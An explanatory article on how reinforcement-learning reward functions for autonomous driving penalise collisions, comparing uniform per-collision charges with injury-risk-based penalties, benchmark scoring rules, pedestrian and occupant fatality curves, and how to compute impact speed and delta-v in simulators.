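# Injury-based and uniform collision penalties in reward functions for autonomous driving

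## What a collision penalty is and the forms it takes

In autonomous driving, a collision penalty is the amount that a training program subtracts from an agent's score when its car hits something. The agent is software that learns to drive by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions in a simulated street, receives a score for the results, and gradually comes to favor the actions that scored better. Programmers don't tell the agent when to brake, so the designer can convey how bad a crash is only through the score, and must decide how many points to subtract for one.

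The reward function is the scoring rule, and designers write the collision term into it in two main ways. A uniform penalty is a fixed amount per collision, or per person involved, regardless of speed. An injury-based penalty equals, or is proportional to, the estimated risk of death or serious injury in that particular collision. It therefore grows with speed and is usually larger for a pedestrian than for someone inside a car. There are also several compromises between the two.

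### How an agent learns to drive

Most of this learning happens in simulators. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) explain in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that the method needs far more experience than anyone could safely gather on real roads. One of their agents went through 630 years of simulated driving in a training run of 8 to 10 days. Porav and Newman (2019) add an ethical reason in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*. Their agent learns what to do in the last moments before a crash, and nobody can stage thousands of such moments with real pedestrians.

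*A Human–Machine Interaction–Experience–Learning Algorithm* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows the training loop for connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data by radio. The scene is a three-lane road with a crosswalk, one pedestrian and three other vehicles. Fifty times a second, the agent receives the positions and speeds of everything in the scene and picks a steering angle and a throttle or brake command. The simulator computes the scene 0.02 seconds later, and the reward function turns the result into a number. The program stores the step in a large memory, draws 128 stored steps at random, and uses them to adjust the agent's neural networks. Each run lasts at most 20 seconds before the scene restarts. The average score settled after about 3,000 runs.

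The number for a single step is the reward. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to steering and braking; Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, define it more strictly as a probability for each action in each situation. The return adds up the rewards of a whole run, with a discount on the later ones:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 incurred fifty steps from now lowers the current return by about 60. Because traffic is partly random, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the average return over all the runs the policy might produce.

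The agent receives a collision penalty only at impact, often well after the mistake that caused it. Many systems therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from any situation. Once the critic has learned that a certain approach speed tends to end in a crash, the agent gets a low estimate for that speed long before any impact.

The collision term has to be a number because the return is a sum. An instruction such as "avoid people if you possibly can" cannot be added to other terms or averaged over outcomes according to their probability. The number also determines how much a crash counts relative to everything else in the reward function, whether or not the designer intended it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) repeats an example from Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the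 road and the reward function slightly penalizes the agent for every moment of delay. If the car waits long enough, the total delay penalty exceeds the collision penalty, and the agent drives into the obstacle.

Constrained training avoids part of this difficulty by measuring harm separately from the reward. The agent maximises its reward while keeping expected harm below a ceiling called the cost limit. Designers must still assign a harm value to each collision.

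### From a fixed charge to one that rises with speed

Shen and colleagues use the simplest form. Their agent loses 100 points if it hits a vehicle, hits a pedestrian, or crosses the road boundary, and it earns 2,000 for reaching the end of the course. A crash also ends the run, so the agent loses its chance to earn the 2,000 points, and the 100-point penalty understates the full effect of a crash. Other designers let the run continue. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the agent earns 1.0 for reaching the goal and loses 0.75 each time it collides.

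Almost all reward functions in this field include a collision term. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the open-source simulator CARLA, lists about 70 papers that have one. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner cite a dozen papers that use the same fixed penalty for every collision. They object that this penalizes a minor bump at low speed as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They also find the size of the penalty hard to interpret, since its effect depends on the size of every other term in the reward.

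Slower driving prevents some collisions, so even a fixed penalty gives the agent an incentive to brake while braking might prevent the crash. Once a crash is certain, a fixed penalty gives the agent no incentive to make the impact less severe.

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) also object that a penalty for collisions alone does not penalise the risky behaviour before a collision. Designers can add a penalty at each risky step, for instance when the time to collision (the seconds until impact if everyone keeps the same speed and path) falls below a threshold. This penalty addresses the probability of a crash but not its severity.

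A more detailed form of penalty varies with the type of road user hit. Li and Okhrin deduct 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a vulnerable road user, meaning a pedestrian or cyclist. Arriving at the destination earns 25. This term ignores speed, so touching a pedestrian at walking pace is penalized more than ramming a car at full speed. Leaving the road is penalized as much as running someone over. Li and Okhrin also train with a cost function based on estimates of injury, which does account for speed.

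Other designers put speed into the charge itself. Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, whose simulated car moves through dense, unruly traffic, use

$$-1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed at the collision in metres per second. Contact at a standstill costs 500 points, a collision at 1 m/s costs 1,500, and one at the car's top speed of 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) costs 36,500. The square gives the charge the same shape as kinetic energy. The formula is the same for a pedestrian, a bus or a wall.

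Sisask and colleagues use a penalty that rises much more slowly with speed. Hitting another vehicle incurs $-C(1 + 0.1v)$, which doubles in size between a standstill and 10 m/s. They draw $C$ at random between 0 and 1 for each agent, so that the simulated town contains both careful and reckless drivers. Between 1 and 6 m/s their penalty rises by 45 per cent, while Cai and Hsu's rises 24-fold. Both formulas penalise faster crashes more, but at very different rates, and neither includes an estimate of injury that could show which rate is right.

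The practical advantage of using speed to judge severity is that the car can measure it. A few designers have instead based the penalty on the damage that the simulator computes, but Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner point out that such damage is extremely hard to calculate outside a simulator.

### Counting people and counting injuries

An injury-risk curve is a formula, fitted to crash data, that gives the probability of a specified injury at a given speed. If the designer uses that probability as the penalty, the penalty rises with speed exactly as the estimated risk of injury does, and the designer does not have to invent the shape of the increase.

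Porav and Newman built such a penalty and set it beside a uniform one. Their agent takes over between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds before a likely collision in CARLA, and it can both brake and steer. They trained one policy on each of two rewards. Reward 1 is

$$R_1 = -(n_{ped} + n_{occ})$$

where $n_{ped}$ is the number of pedestrians involved in the collision and $n_{occ}$ the number of car occupants. Reward 2 replaces each person with that person's estimated risk:

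$$R_2 = -\left(n_{ped}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{6.9-0.09v}} + n_{occ}\left(\frac{0.621\,\Delta v}{71}\right)^4\right)$$

For pedestrians, $v$ is the car's speed at impact. For occupants, $\Delta v$ is the change in their vehicle's velocity during the crash. Both are in km/h, and the factor 0.621 converts to miles per hour, the unit of the original occupant curve. Porav and Newman cap the occupant risk at 1, which it reaches at a $\Delta v$ of about 114 km/h. They took the pedestrian curve from German accident records and the occupant curve from American work on frontal crashes, and they stress that a designer could substitute others.

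Worked out for one person at several speeds, the two rewards look like this:

| Speed (km/h) | Reward 1, anyone | Reward 2, pedestrian at this impact speed | Reward 2, occupant at this delta-v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −0.002 | −0.0001 |
| 30 | −1 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| 50 | −1 | −0.083 | −0.037 |
| 70 | −1 | −0.354 | −0.141 |
| 100 | −1 | −0.891 | −0.585 |

The last two columns describe different crashes, because delta-v is normally well below the speed at which two cars meet. The table still shows how much reward 1 leaves out. Under reward 2, hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h is about 34 times as bad as hitting one at 10 km/h. Setting every risk in reward 2 to 1, as though each person involved were certain to die, gives reward 1.

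Both rewards consist only of a collision term, so a run without a crash scores zero, and neither reward weighs injuries against travel time or comfort. Porav and Newman count it as an advantage that they had no weights to tune, but this advantage depends on the task. Their agent acts only in the last second and a half, when progress along the route hardly matters. An agent that had to drive across a city on reward 2 alone could get a perfect score by never moving.

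Porav and Newman describe reward 1 inconsistently. In the text they call it uniform, with "-1 for any type of collision", and in the abstract they describe a fixed penalty for any and all collisions, but their equation subtracts one point for each person involved. The two versions agree only when exactly one person is involved. A crash involving four car occupants gets a penalty of 1 under the text and 4 under the equation. The per-person penalty is the better reading, since the sentence after the equation and the paper's conclusion both describe it that way. Porav and Newman define $n_{occ}$ only as the car occupants "involved in the accident", so anyone who rebuilds the experiment still has to decide whether to count the agent's own passengers.

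### What current benchmarks charge

The public benchmarks that researchers use to compare driving software distinguish collisions only by the type of object struck. NAVSIM, which tests four-second driving plans on recorded scenes, multiplies the rest of the score by a collision factor. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) sets this factor at 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone and is at fault, and 0 if it causes any other collision. Denting another car therefore reduces the score to zero, as does killing a pedestrian. The comparison in *FlowR2A* (2026) shows that the second version of NAVSIM keeps this factor, and *ReactDrive* (November 2026) still reports the original score. The older nuPlan benchmark uses the same three values (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024).

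CARLA's public leaderboard does distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current version, the driving score is multiplied by $1/(1+\sum c)$, where each collision adds a coefficient $c$ of 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle or 0.60 for a static object. One pedestrian collision therefore halves the score, and one vehicle collision cuts it by about 41 per cent. None of the three benchmarks accounts for impact speed when scoring a collision, so a car that brakes from 50 km/h to 10 km/h before an unavoidable impact receives the same collision penalty as one that does not brake.

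## Deciding what to count: what each penalty makes the car do

Training pushes a policy toward the lowest expected total of whatever the penalty measures. As Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, expected return ranks all possible policies, so changing the measure can change which policy ranks first. A better learning algorithm only gets closer to that policy. If the penalty is one point per collision, the best policy is the one with the fewest expected collisions, and if the penalty equals the risk of death, it is the one with the fewest expected deaths. These are the same policy in a great deal of traffic, and a little algebra shows where they differ.

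### What each penalty minimises

Assume for the moment that the reward function has no term except the collision penalty, and that a late crash counts as much as an early one. A car is approaching one pedestrian and can take some action $a$, such as braking hard. Write $p(a)$ for the probability that the car then hits the pedestrian, and $s(a)$ for the average risk of death over the impacts that might result. The expected uniform charge $U$ and the expected injury-based charge $H$ are

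$$U(a) = p(a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H(a) = p(a)\,s(a)$$

If several people are at risk, each adds a term of this kind, and the totals are the expected number of people struck and the expected number killed. A uniform penalty per collision, instead of per person, gives the expected number of collisions.

The reward function subtracts the probability of death at each impact, so the simulator doesn't need to determine whether anyone dies. Randomly sampling deaths with that probability and subtracting one point for each would give the same expected penalty. But at 30 km/h, only about one impact in 68 would then be penalized, and the agent would learn slowly from so rare a signal.

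Now compare two actions, A and B, where A is less likely to end in a collision. A always scores better under the uniform penalty. B scores better under the injury-based penalty exactly when

$$\frac{s(A)}{s(B)} > \frac{p(B)}{p(A)}$$

In words, the collisions that follow A must be deadlier than those that follow B, and by a larger factor than the one by which B makes a collision more likely. If A also makes any impact slower, the left side is below 1 and the condition cannot hold, so both penalties rank A first. If the two actions are equally likely to end in a collision, the uniform penalty scores them the same and only the injury-based penalty separates them. (A designer who uses one curve for pedestrians and another for car occupants creates further disagreements, because two people in equally fast crashes then count differently.)

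The examples below all use the pedestrian curve from Porav and Newman's reward 2, which gives these risks of death:

| Impact speed (km/h) | Risk of death | Impacts per expected death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 404 |
| 20 | 0.0061 | 165 |
| 30 | 0.0148 | 68 |
| 40 | 0.0356 | 28 |
| 50 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 60 | 0.182 | 5.5 |

### When the car cannot miss

A pedestrian steps out 10.6 metres in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. Porav and Newman's agent can brake at 9.8 m/s² at most, so the car needs at least 14.2 metres to stop. If it brakes at once, it hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h instead of 60 km/h.

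The uniform penalty is 1 whether or not the car brakes. Braking reduces the injury-based penalty by 92 per cent, from 0.182 to 0.015, so only that penalty gives the agent a reason to brake. Knox and colleagues repeat a general warning from earlier work that leaving an outcome out of a reward function amounts to declaring indifference to it, as the uniform penalty does with injury.

When the collision penalty leaves the agent indifferent, the other terms in the reward function determine what it does. Many designers subtract points for strong deceleration because passengers dislike it, and Abouelazm and colleagues found two reward functions that penalise hard braking outright. If a small penalty of this kind is added to a uniform collision penalty, the agent scores better by hitting the pedestrian at full speed than by braking before impact.

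Some penalties also don't depend on when the collision happens. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds and gives −5 to any stretch in which the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre. The penalty is the same whatever the speed of the impact and whenever it occurs within the stretch. Swerving that far off the road to avoid hitting someone also scores −5, so the agent gains nothing by doing it.

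In other systems the timing of a crash does affect the penalty, so even a uniform penalty gives the car a weak incentive to brake. In the example, braking delays the impact by about 0.2 seconds, which makes the penalty about 2 per cent smaller with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second. The effect is larger in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026), where a planner simulates many possible futures before each move. Its collision penalty is a constant divided by the number of simulated steps before the crash, on the reasoning that distant crashes are less likely to happen in practice. The penalty for a crash four steps away is therefore three quarters of the penalty for one three steps away. Postponing an impact reduces the penalty by the same amount whether or not the later impact is gentler.

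A case close to the example happened in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, when a child ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, in front of a driverless Waymo car. According to the company's account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before it hit the child, who stood up and walked to the sidewalk. In Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation and lists one injury (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in the comparison, but if its figures are right, a uniform count gives the car and the human driver the same score, one collision each, while the pedestrian curve puts the risk from the car's impact at about a third of the risk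 from the human's.

### An even chance at 60 km/h or a certainty at 30

Suppose the car has a choice. It can swerve without braking, with a 50 per cent chance of missing the pedestrian altogether and a 50 per cent chance of an impact at 60 km/h. Or it can brake in its lane and hit the pedestrian for certain at 30 km/h. (Tyres that are braking at their limit have little grip left for steering, so a car can't do both at full strength.)

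Swerving strikes an expected 0.5 people and braking strikes 1, so an agent trained on the uniform penalty swerves. Swerving causes 0.091 expected deaths and braking causes 0.015, about one sixth as many, so an agent trained on the curve brakes. The condition derived above holds easily because an impact at 60 km/h is 12 times as deadly as one at 30 km/h, while braking only doubles the chance of an impact.

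If the same situation arose a thousand times, swerving would leave 500 people untouched, 409 struck but alive, and 91 dead. Braking would strike all 1,000 people and kill 15. A car using the uniform penalty would swerve, which prevents 500 collisions but causes 76 more deaths. Most people would probably choose to brake, but each option has an advantage, so a designer may reasonably want a second opinion.

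Knox and colleagues describe a test in which the designer works out the odds at which the reward function values a gamble the same as a certain result, then asks the people affected whether those odds are acceptable. Under the uniform penalty, any chance of a miss justifies the swerve, even one in a hundred. An agent trained on the curve swerves only if its chance of missing is better than 92 per cent. Few pedestrians seem likely to accept the first figure. The second is debatable because it excludes nonfatal injuries.

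### Fourteen slow contacts for one fast one

That omission matters more at lower speeds. The risk is 0.036 for an impact at 40 km/h and 0.0025 for one at 10 km/h, so about 14 impacts at 10 km/h are as bad as one at 40 km/h under the risk curve, but 14 times as bad under the uniform penalty.

The low penalty for slow collisions does little damage when the collision penalty is the whole reward. A slow contact is still penalised more than no contact, so the agent avoids it if it can. It will accept a guaranteed bump at 10 km/h only to escape something worse, such as a chance above 7 per cent of hitting someone at 40 km/h, and many careful drivers would do the same. The low penalty becomes a problem when the agent also earns points for progress. The penalty for a contact at 10 km/h is about one four-hundredth of that for a certain death, so in a crowd that never quite clears, an agent may score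 better by nudging people aside than by waiting.

NHTSA had to decide whether low-speed contacts are close to harmless when it wrote a standard for automatic emergency braking. Under the standard, a car fails if it touches the pedestrian dummy in a track test at any speed. Volkswagen and Toyota asked the agency to allow contact at up to about 10 km/h. It refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), restating its view that "striking a person with a vehicle is unacceptable at any speed".

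According to NHTSA, a pedestrian hit at 0 to 5 mph (up to 8 km/h) has a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury, a 4 per cent chance of a moderate one, and a 1 per cent chance of a serious injury or worse. At those rates, 14 slow contacts would produce ten or eleven minor injuries, about half a moderate one, and 0.14 serious or worse. NHTSA estimated that allowing slow contact would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and 1 death a year in the United States, and would cost $179.1 million, or 4.9 per cent of the benefit of pedestrian braking under the rule. A penalty based on the risk of death would count only one of these 2,227 casualties.

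For people in cars, the penalty is even closer to zero. When a car hits a stationary car of equal weight at 10 mph (16 km/h) and the two move on together, each changes velocity by about 8 km/h. Porav and Newman's reward 2 subtracts roughly 0.00002 per occupant for that crash. NHTSA estimates that such a crash has a 21.9 per cent chance of causing a minor injury and a 0.7 per cent chance of causing a serious one, though it warns that its data on slow rear-end crashes are too limited for precise conclusions.

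A designer can restore the penalty for slow contact by adding a fixed amount for any collision. *How to Brake?* (2025) uses an equivalent design, in which the emergency-braking agent loses points in proportion to the square of the relative speed at impact and separately earns a fixed bonus if it avoids a collision.

### The case for counting collisions

Slow contact is the best example for supporters of a uniform penalty. Their other main argument is that such a penalty needs no injury model. A simulator can always detect that two objects have touched, but to estimate an injury, the designer also has to know who was hit and how fast, and must trust a curve fitted to past crashes. Abouelazm and colleagues, who favour penalties that reflect severity, concede that accurately attributing a collision to a type of road user or a level of severity is a significant challenge.

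How much this matters depends on the decision. When the car cannot avoid a collision, the designer only has to believe that slower impacts are less deadly to prefer braking. In the choice between swerving and braking, swerving is better only if an impact at 60 km/h is less than twice as deadly as one at 30 km/h. The curve makes it 12 times as deadly, so braking would still be better even if that ratio were up to six times too large. The figure of 14 slow contacts is much less reliable because it comes from the bottom of the curve, where deaths are rare and the formula gives a risk of 0.001 even for a car at a standstill. A designer who distrusts injury models therefore has good reason to distrust them about slow contact, but much less reason to ignore speed altogether.

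The third argument is that braking usually lowers both the chance of an impact and its speed, in which case the two penalties agree and the simpler one will do. Some arithmetic shows how far this goes. To stop short of a stationary obstacle, a car at speed $v$ with deceleration $b$ must start braking when the time to collision is at least

$$\frac{v}{2b}$$

At 60 km/h and 9.8 m/s² this is 0.85 seconds. With more warning than that, hard braking prevents the collision and scores best under either penalty. With less warning, straight-line braking can only soften the impact, which the uniform penalty does not reward. The window grows with speed, reaching 1.5 seconds at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the fastest case in Porav and Newman's scenarios.

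Pedestrians, however, are usually moving. In the example of the car that cannot miss, braking delays the impact by 0.2 seconds, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers another 30 centimetres in that time, which is sometimes enough to get clear. If this happens in one case out of twenty, braking reduces the expected number of people struck from 1 to 0.95, which gives an agent trained on the uniform penalty a reason to brake. Since an agent can rarely be sure that a crash is unavoidable, it may well learn to brake in most of these situations. The incentive is weak, though, because braking reduces the expected uniform penalty by only 5 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the expected injury-based penalty. A modest penalty for discomfort could offset the first reduction but would be far too small to offset the second.

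Hard braking can save a pedestrian but cause a rear-end crash, so the speed term in *How to Brake?* covers the vehicle behind as well as the one in front. A uniform penalty per collision gives the agent no basis for choosing between the risk of a gentle touch in front and the risk of a violent crash from behind. Carmakers raised the same worry about rear-end crashes against the no-contact rule, arguing that a system tuned never to touch anything will also brake for things that aren't there. NHTSA called this speculative but acknowledged that nobody had data on how often it would happen. The question is still open. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated November 24, 2026, proposes moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 and asks for data on false braking. It also reports that current cars have trouble avoiding contact consistently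 at high speed and in poor light.

### The case for weighting by injury

Knox and colleagues repeat a standard textbook rule that a reward function should measure the outcomes people want and leave the agent to find out how to achieve them. People want to avoid collisions mainly because collisions hurt and kill. Road statistics can have the same problem as a reward function that penalizes all collisions equally. Knox and colleagues note that miles driven per collision is ambiguous because it ignores severity, and that miles per fatality removes the ambiguity.

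The other advantage of an injury-based penalty is that it still distinguishes better outcomes from worse ones once the car can no longer avoid a crash. Even a regulator that counts any contact as a failure sometimes needs this information. In NHTSA's 2023 track tests, one car avoided contact in almost every test. The exceptions were three of the five tests with a braking vehicle ahead, in which it hit that vehicle at about 5 km/h or less. Under the rule those runs are failures, just as if the car had never braked, but the agency reasonably cited the low speeds as evidence that carmakers could meet the standard. An agent that receives only the collision count cannot take impact speed into account in this way.

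A penalty based only on the risk of death leaves out other injuries, which can occur even in slow collisions. Which injuries the penalty counts can change whether the car brakes or swerves in the swerving example. By NHTSA's figures, 80 per cent of pedestrians hit at under 8 km/h suffer some injury. If the share is at least as high at 30 km/h, an impact at 60 km/h can be at most 1.25 times as likely to injure, because no probability exceeds 1. This is well below the factor of two that would justify braking, so an agent penalized for the risk of any injury swerves, as does the agent with the uniform penalty. A penalty for serious injury falls somewhere between the penalties for death and for any injury, depending on the curve for serious injury.

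## Choosing the injury-risk curves and computing their inputs

Published estimates of the risk of death for a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h have ranged from about 10 to 90 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in which crashes were recorded. A designer who uses a published curve to set a penalty therefore needs to know which crashes it was fitted to and which injury it predicts, and then needs to extract from the simulator the speed that the curve takes as input.

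### Fitting a curve to crash records

An investigator's file on a pedestrian crash gives an estimated impact speed and says whether the person died. To turn a few hundred such files into a curve, most researchers use logistic regression, which assumes that the risk has the form

$$P(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bv)}}$$

and finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the recorded deaths and survivals most probable. The slope $b$ sets how steeply the risk climbs, and $a$ slides the whole curve towards higher or lower speeds.

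The pedestrian curve in Porav and Newman's reward 2 dates from 2009. Rosén and Sander fitted it to cases from the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), whose teams measure the evidence at crash scenes, as they explain in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*. The sample was 490 people aged 15 or over who were hit by the front of a passenger car between 1999 and 2007, 36 of whom died. (Porav and Newman overstate the sample as 2,127 pedestrians.) The fit gave $a = -6.9$ and $b = 0.090$. With these values, the odds of death (deaths divided by survivals) double with every 7.7 km/h of impact speed and are even at 77 km/h.

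Deaths are overrepresented in crash databases because investigators and police are more likely to attend a severe crash than a mild one. Suppose a database records every fatal crash but only one in ten of the others. The odds of death in the data are then ten times too high at every speed. This adds 2.3 to $a$ in the formula and leaves $b$ unchanged, so the estimated risk at 50 km/h is 48 per cent instead of 8.

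Errors of about this size were once common. Rosén, Stigson and Sander, in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact*, found that every paper written before 2000 used data heavily biased towards severe and fatal injuries. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) repeats a European estimate that 5 per cent of pedestrians die at 32 km/h, 45 per cent at 48 km/h and 85 per cent at 64 km/h. Rosén and Sander's curve gives 2, 7 and 24 per cent at the same speeds.

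The tenfold error inflates the penalty and also shrinks the relative difference between slow and fast impacts. Risk cannot exceed 1, so the inflated curve flattens out early. An impact at 60 km/h then looks only five times as deadly as one at 30 km/h, instead of 12 times, and the agent gains less by braking.

The remedy is to give each survivor's record more weight. Rosén and Sander set their weights by comparing GIDAS with national statistics. The weights can be so large that a few unusual cases distort a curve. In one American dataset that the National Academies describe, 1,914 car occupants represent 1,083,164, an average of about 566 each. Weighting to police statistics also can't account for crashes that nobody reported. The French study *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) adds a correction for mild injuries missing from police records. It also replaces speed with its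 square, to match the energy of the collision.

The recorded speeds are estimates too. In about 85 per cent of GIDAS pedestrian cases, investigators calculate the speed from the braking distance and an assumed deceleration, and an error of 10 per cent in each produces an error of about 7 per cent in the speed. Such random errors flatten a risk curve. To estimate by how much, Rosén and Sander added more random error to their 490 speeds, measured how $a$ and $b$ changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. They concluded that their curve is reliable up to 50 km/h and may be somewhat too low above that.

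The logistic formula is a weakness at low speeds because it never reaches zero. This curve gives a risk of 0.001 even for a stationary car. Half of the deaths in the GIDAS data happened at 57 km/h or more, so the data provide little evidence about risk at walking pace. A designer can subtract 0.001 at every speed, but this cuts the penalty at 10 km/h by about 40 per cent, and an impact at 40 km/h then counts as much as 24 impacts at 10 km/h instead of 14. Leaving the 0.001 in amounts to a very small fixed penalty for hitting anyone.

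### The occupant curve

The curve for people in cars is older and rougher. Joksch published it in 1993 as a rule of thumb:

$$P = \left(\frac{\Delta v}{71}\right)^4$$

with delta-v in miles per hour. The data were American crash records from 1980 to 1986, which showed whether the driver survived. Delta-v was missing from a large number of them. When Joksch filled the gaps by two different methods, the curve kept its shape but moved down, which suggests that a curve fitted only to the complete records overstates the risk.

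Evans followed in 1994 with separate estimates for deaths and severe injuries, and for belted and unbelted drivers. Evans (2004), in *Vehicle mass and size*, fits a later curve to deaths of unbelted drivers in crashes of all types. Its exponent is 3.54 instead of 4, and its risk of death also reaches 100% at 114 km/h (71 mph). Evans calls the curve's abrupt stop at that speed unrealistic.

Porav and Newman describe this work inaccurately. They write that Joksch and Evans analysed crash tests to find the risk of severe injury to front-seat occupants in frontal impacts, then call the result the risk of fatal injury. "Fatal" is correct, because Joksch counted driver deaths in real crashes rather than analysing crash tests. Both halves of reward 2 therefore predict death, so adding them is legitimate.

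The curves still come from different countries and periods, with pedestrian data from Germany around the turn of the century and driver data from the United States in the early 1980s. The Federal Highway Administration notes that better car bodies, more seat-belt use and better emergency care have shifted occupant curves towards higher speeds, so reward 2 probably overstates the danger to people in a modern car. *Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury* offers a better-matched pair. It uses the same logistic method to fit curves for British pedestrians and belted British drivers, with separate driver curves for frontal and side impacts. For newer American data, NHTSA has fitted occupant curves to crashes from 2010 to 2015. It warns that the sample contains too many severe crashes, has many missing delta-v values and lacks injury scores for people in cars more than ten years old.

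### Getting the speeds out of the simulator

For a pedestrian, the input is the car's speed in the last simulation step before contact. For occupants it is delta-v, which depends on the masses of both vehicles. If vehicles A and B meet head-on or nose to tail and stay locked together, momentum is conserved and they leave at the common velocity

$$V = \frac{m_A v_A + m_B v_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Subtracting A's original velocity gives A's delta-v:

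$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,|v_A - v_B|$$

Each vehicle's delta-v is thus the closing speed times the other vehicle's share of the total mass. If a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg car collide at a closing speed of 80 km/h, the lighter car's velocity changes by 80 × 2,500/4,000 = 50 km/h and the heavier car's by 30 km/h. Joksch's formula gives each occupant of the lighter car a risk of 0.037 and each occupant of the heavier car a risk of 0.005, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

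This dependence on mass allows a check on the exponent without speed estimates. If risk rises as the fourth power of delta-v, the ratio of driver deaths in two colliding cars should be the fourth power of their mass ratio. Evans counted 15,356 unbelted drivers who died in 13,162 head-on crashes and found an exponent of 3.58. Evans attributes the close match with 3.54 to luck, because the calculation leaves out so much, but the steepness of the occupant curve is well supported.

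The simulator can also supply delta-v directly, as the difference between a vehicle's velocity just after the crash and just before it. This is convenient but easy to get wrong. *The Appropriate Use of “Delta-V” in Describing Accident Severity* (1999) criticizes researchers' loose use of the term and stresses that it means a difference between vectors. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a side impact pushes it sideways at 30 km/h. Its speed rises by only about 8 km/h, but its delta-v is 30 km/h. A program that subtracts speeds instead of velocities would understate the risk by a factor of about 170.

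The measurement must also cover only the crash. A car that brakes at 9.8 m/s² for half a second before impact loses about 18 km/h. If the program takes its "before" velocity from the start of that half second, a true delta-v of 30 km/h becomes 48, the risk rises sixfold, and the reward function penalizes the agent for braking. In a slow rear-end crash, the vehicles can also rebound and separate at about a quarter of their closing speed, which raises both delta-v values by a quarter and the risk to about two and a half times what it would be if the vehicles stayed locked together.

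When a car hits a pedestrian, the car's occupants face very little risk. By Evans's arithmetic, if an 1,800 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's delta-v is 48 km/h and the car's is 2 km/h. Joksch's formula gives a risk of about one in ten million for the car's occupants at that delta-v. Counting the agent's own passengers therefore makes no practical difference to the penalty for a pedestrian crash under reward 2, whereas each passenger would add a full point under reward 1.

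Delta-v does not account for the direction of impact. When two cars of equal mass collide, both have the same delta-v, but Evans reports that a driver whose car is hit on the right side is 4.5 times as likely to die as the driver of the car hit at the front. For impacts on the left, where American drivers sit, the factor is 10. An agent that swerves may expose its own side or hit the side of another car, and a single occupant curve does not increase the penalty for the added risk.

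Swerving creates a similar problem with pedestrians, because it turns some frontal impacts into sideswipes and the usual curves describe only frontal impacts. In *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor at Waymo estimated injury risk from dashboard-camera footage of 42 real collisions in Los Angeles. For contact with the side of a vehicle, they divided the speed by 1.5, so a sideswipe at 15 mph counted as a frontal impact at 10 mph. A designer could apply the same correction in a simulator.

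These calculations assume that the agent receives the penalty at the moment of impact, when every speed is known. Li and Okhrin instead penalize risk along the planned path, so their program must predict where every road user will be. It represents each predicted position as a bell-shaped probability distribution and computes a collision probability wherever the expected paths overlap. A wrong prediction therefore distorts the penalty even if the injury curve is correct.

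### Grading injuries short of death

Most pedestrians who are hit survive. Campolettano and colleagues cite an analysis of GIDAS in which about 88 per cent of pedestrian collisions caused nothing worse than a moderate injury. To count survivors' injuries, a designer needs a severity scale, and nearly all crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). It scores each injury as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (maximal). A person with several injuries is given the highest of their scores, called the MAIS. "AIS3+" means an injury of grade 3 or worse, and some researchers write "3+F" to include everyone who died.

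"Serious" and "severe" therefore have definite meanings, and a designer who treats either as meaning "fatal" can be wrong by a large factor. For occupants, the table below compares Joksch's curve with injury rates that the Federal Highway Administration reports for American crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. The injury rates are averages over bands of delta-v.

| Delta-v (km/h) | Death, Joksch | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Band for the injury rates (km/h) |
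|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 1–16 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0.106 | 0.026 | 17–32 |
| 50 | 0.037 | 0.534 | 0.279 | 49–64 |
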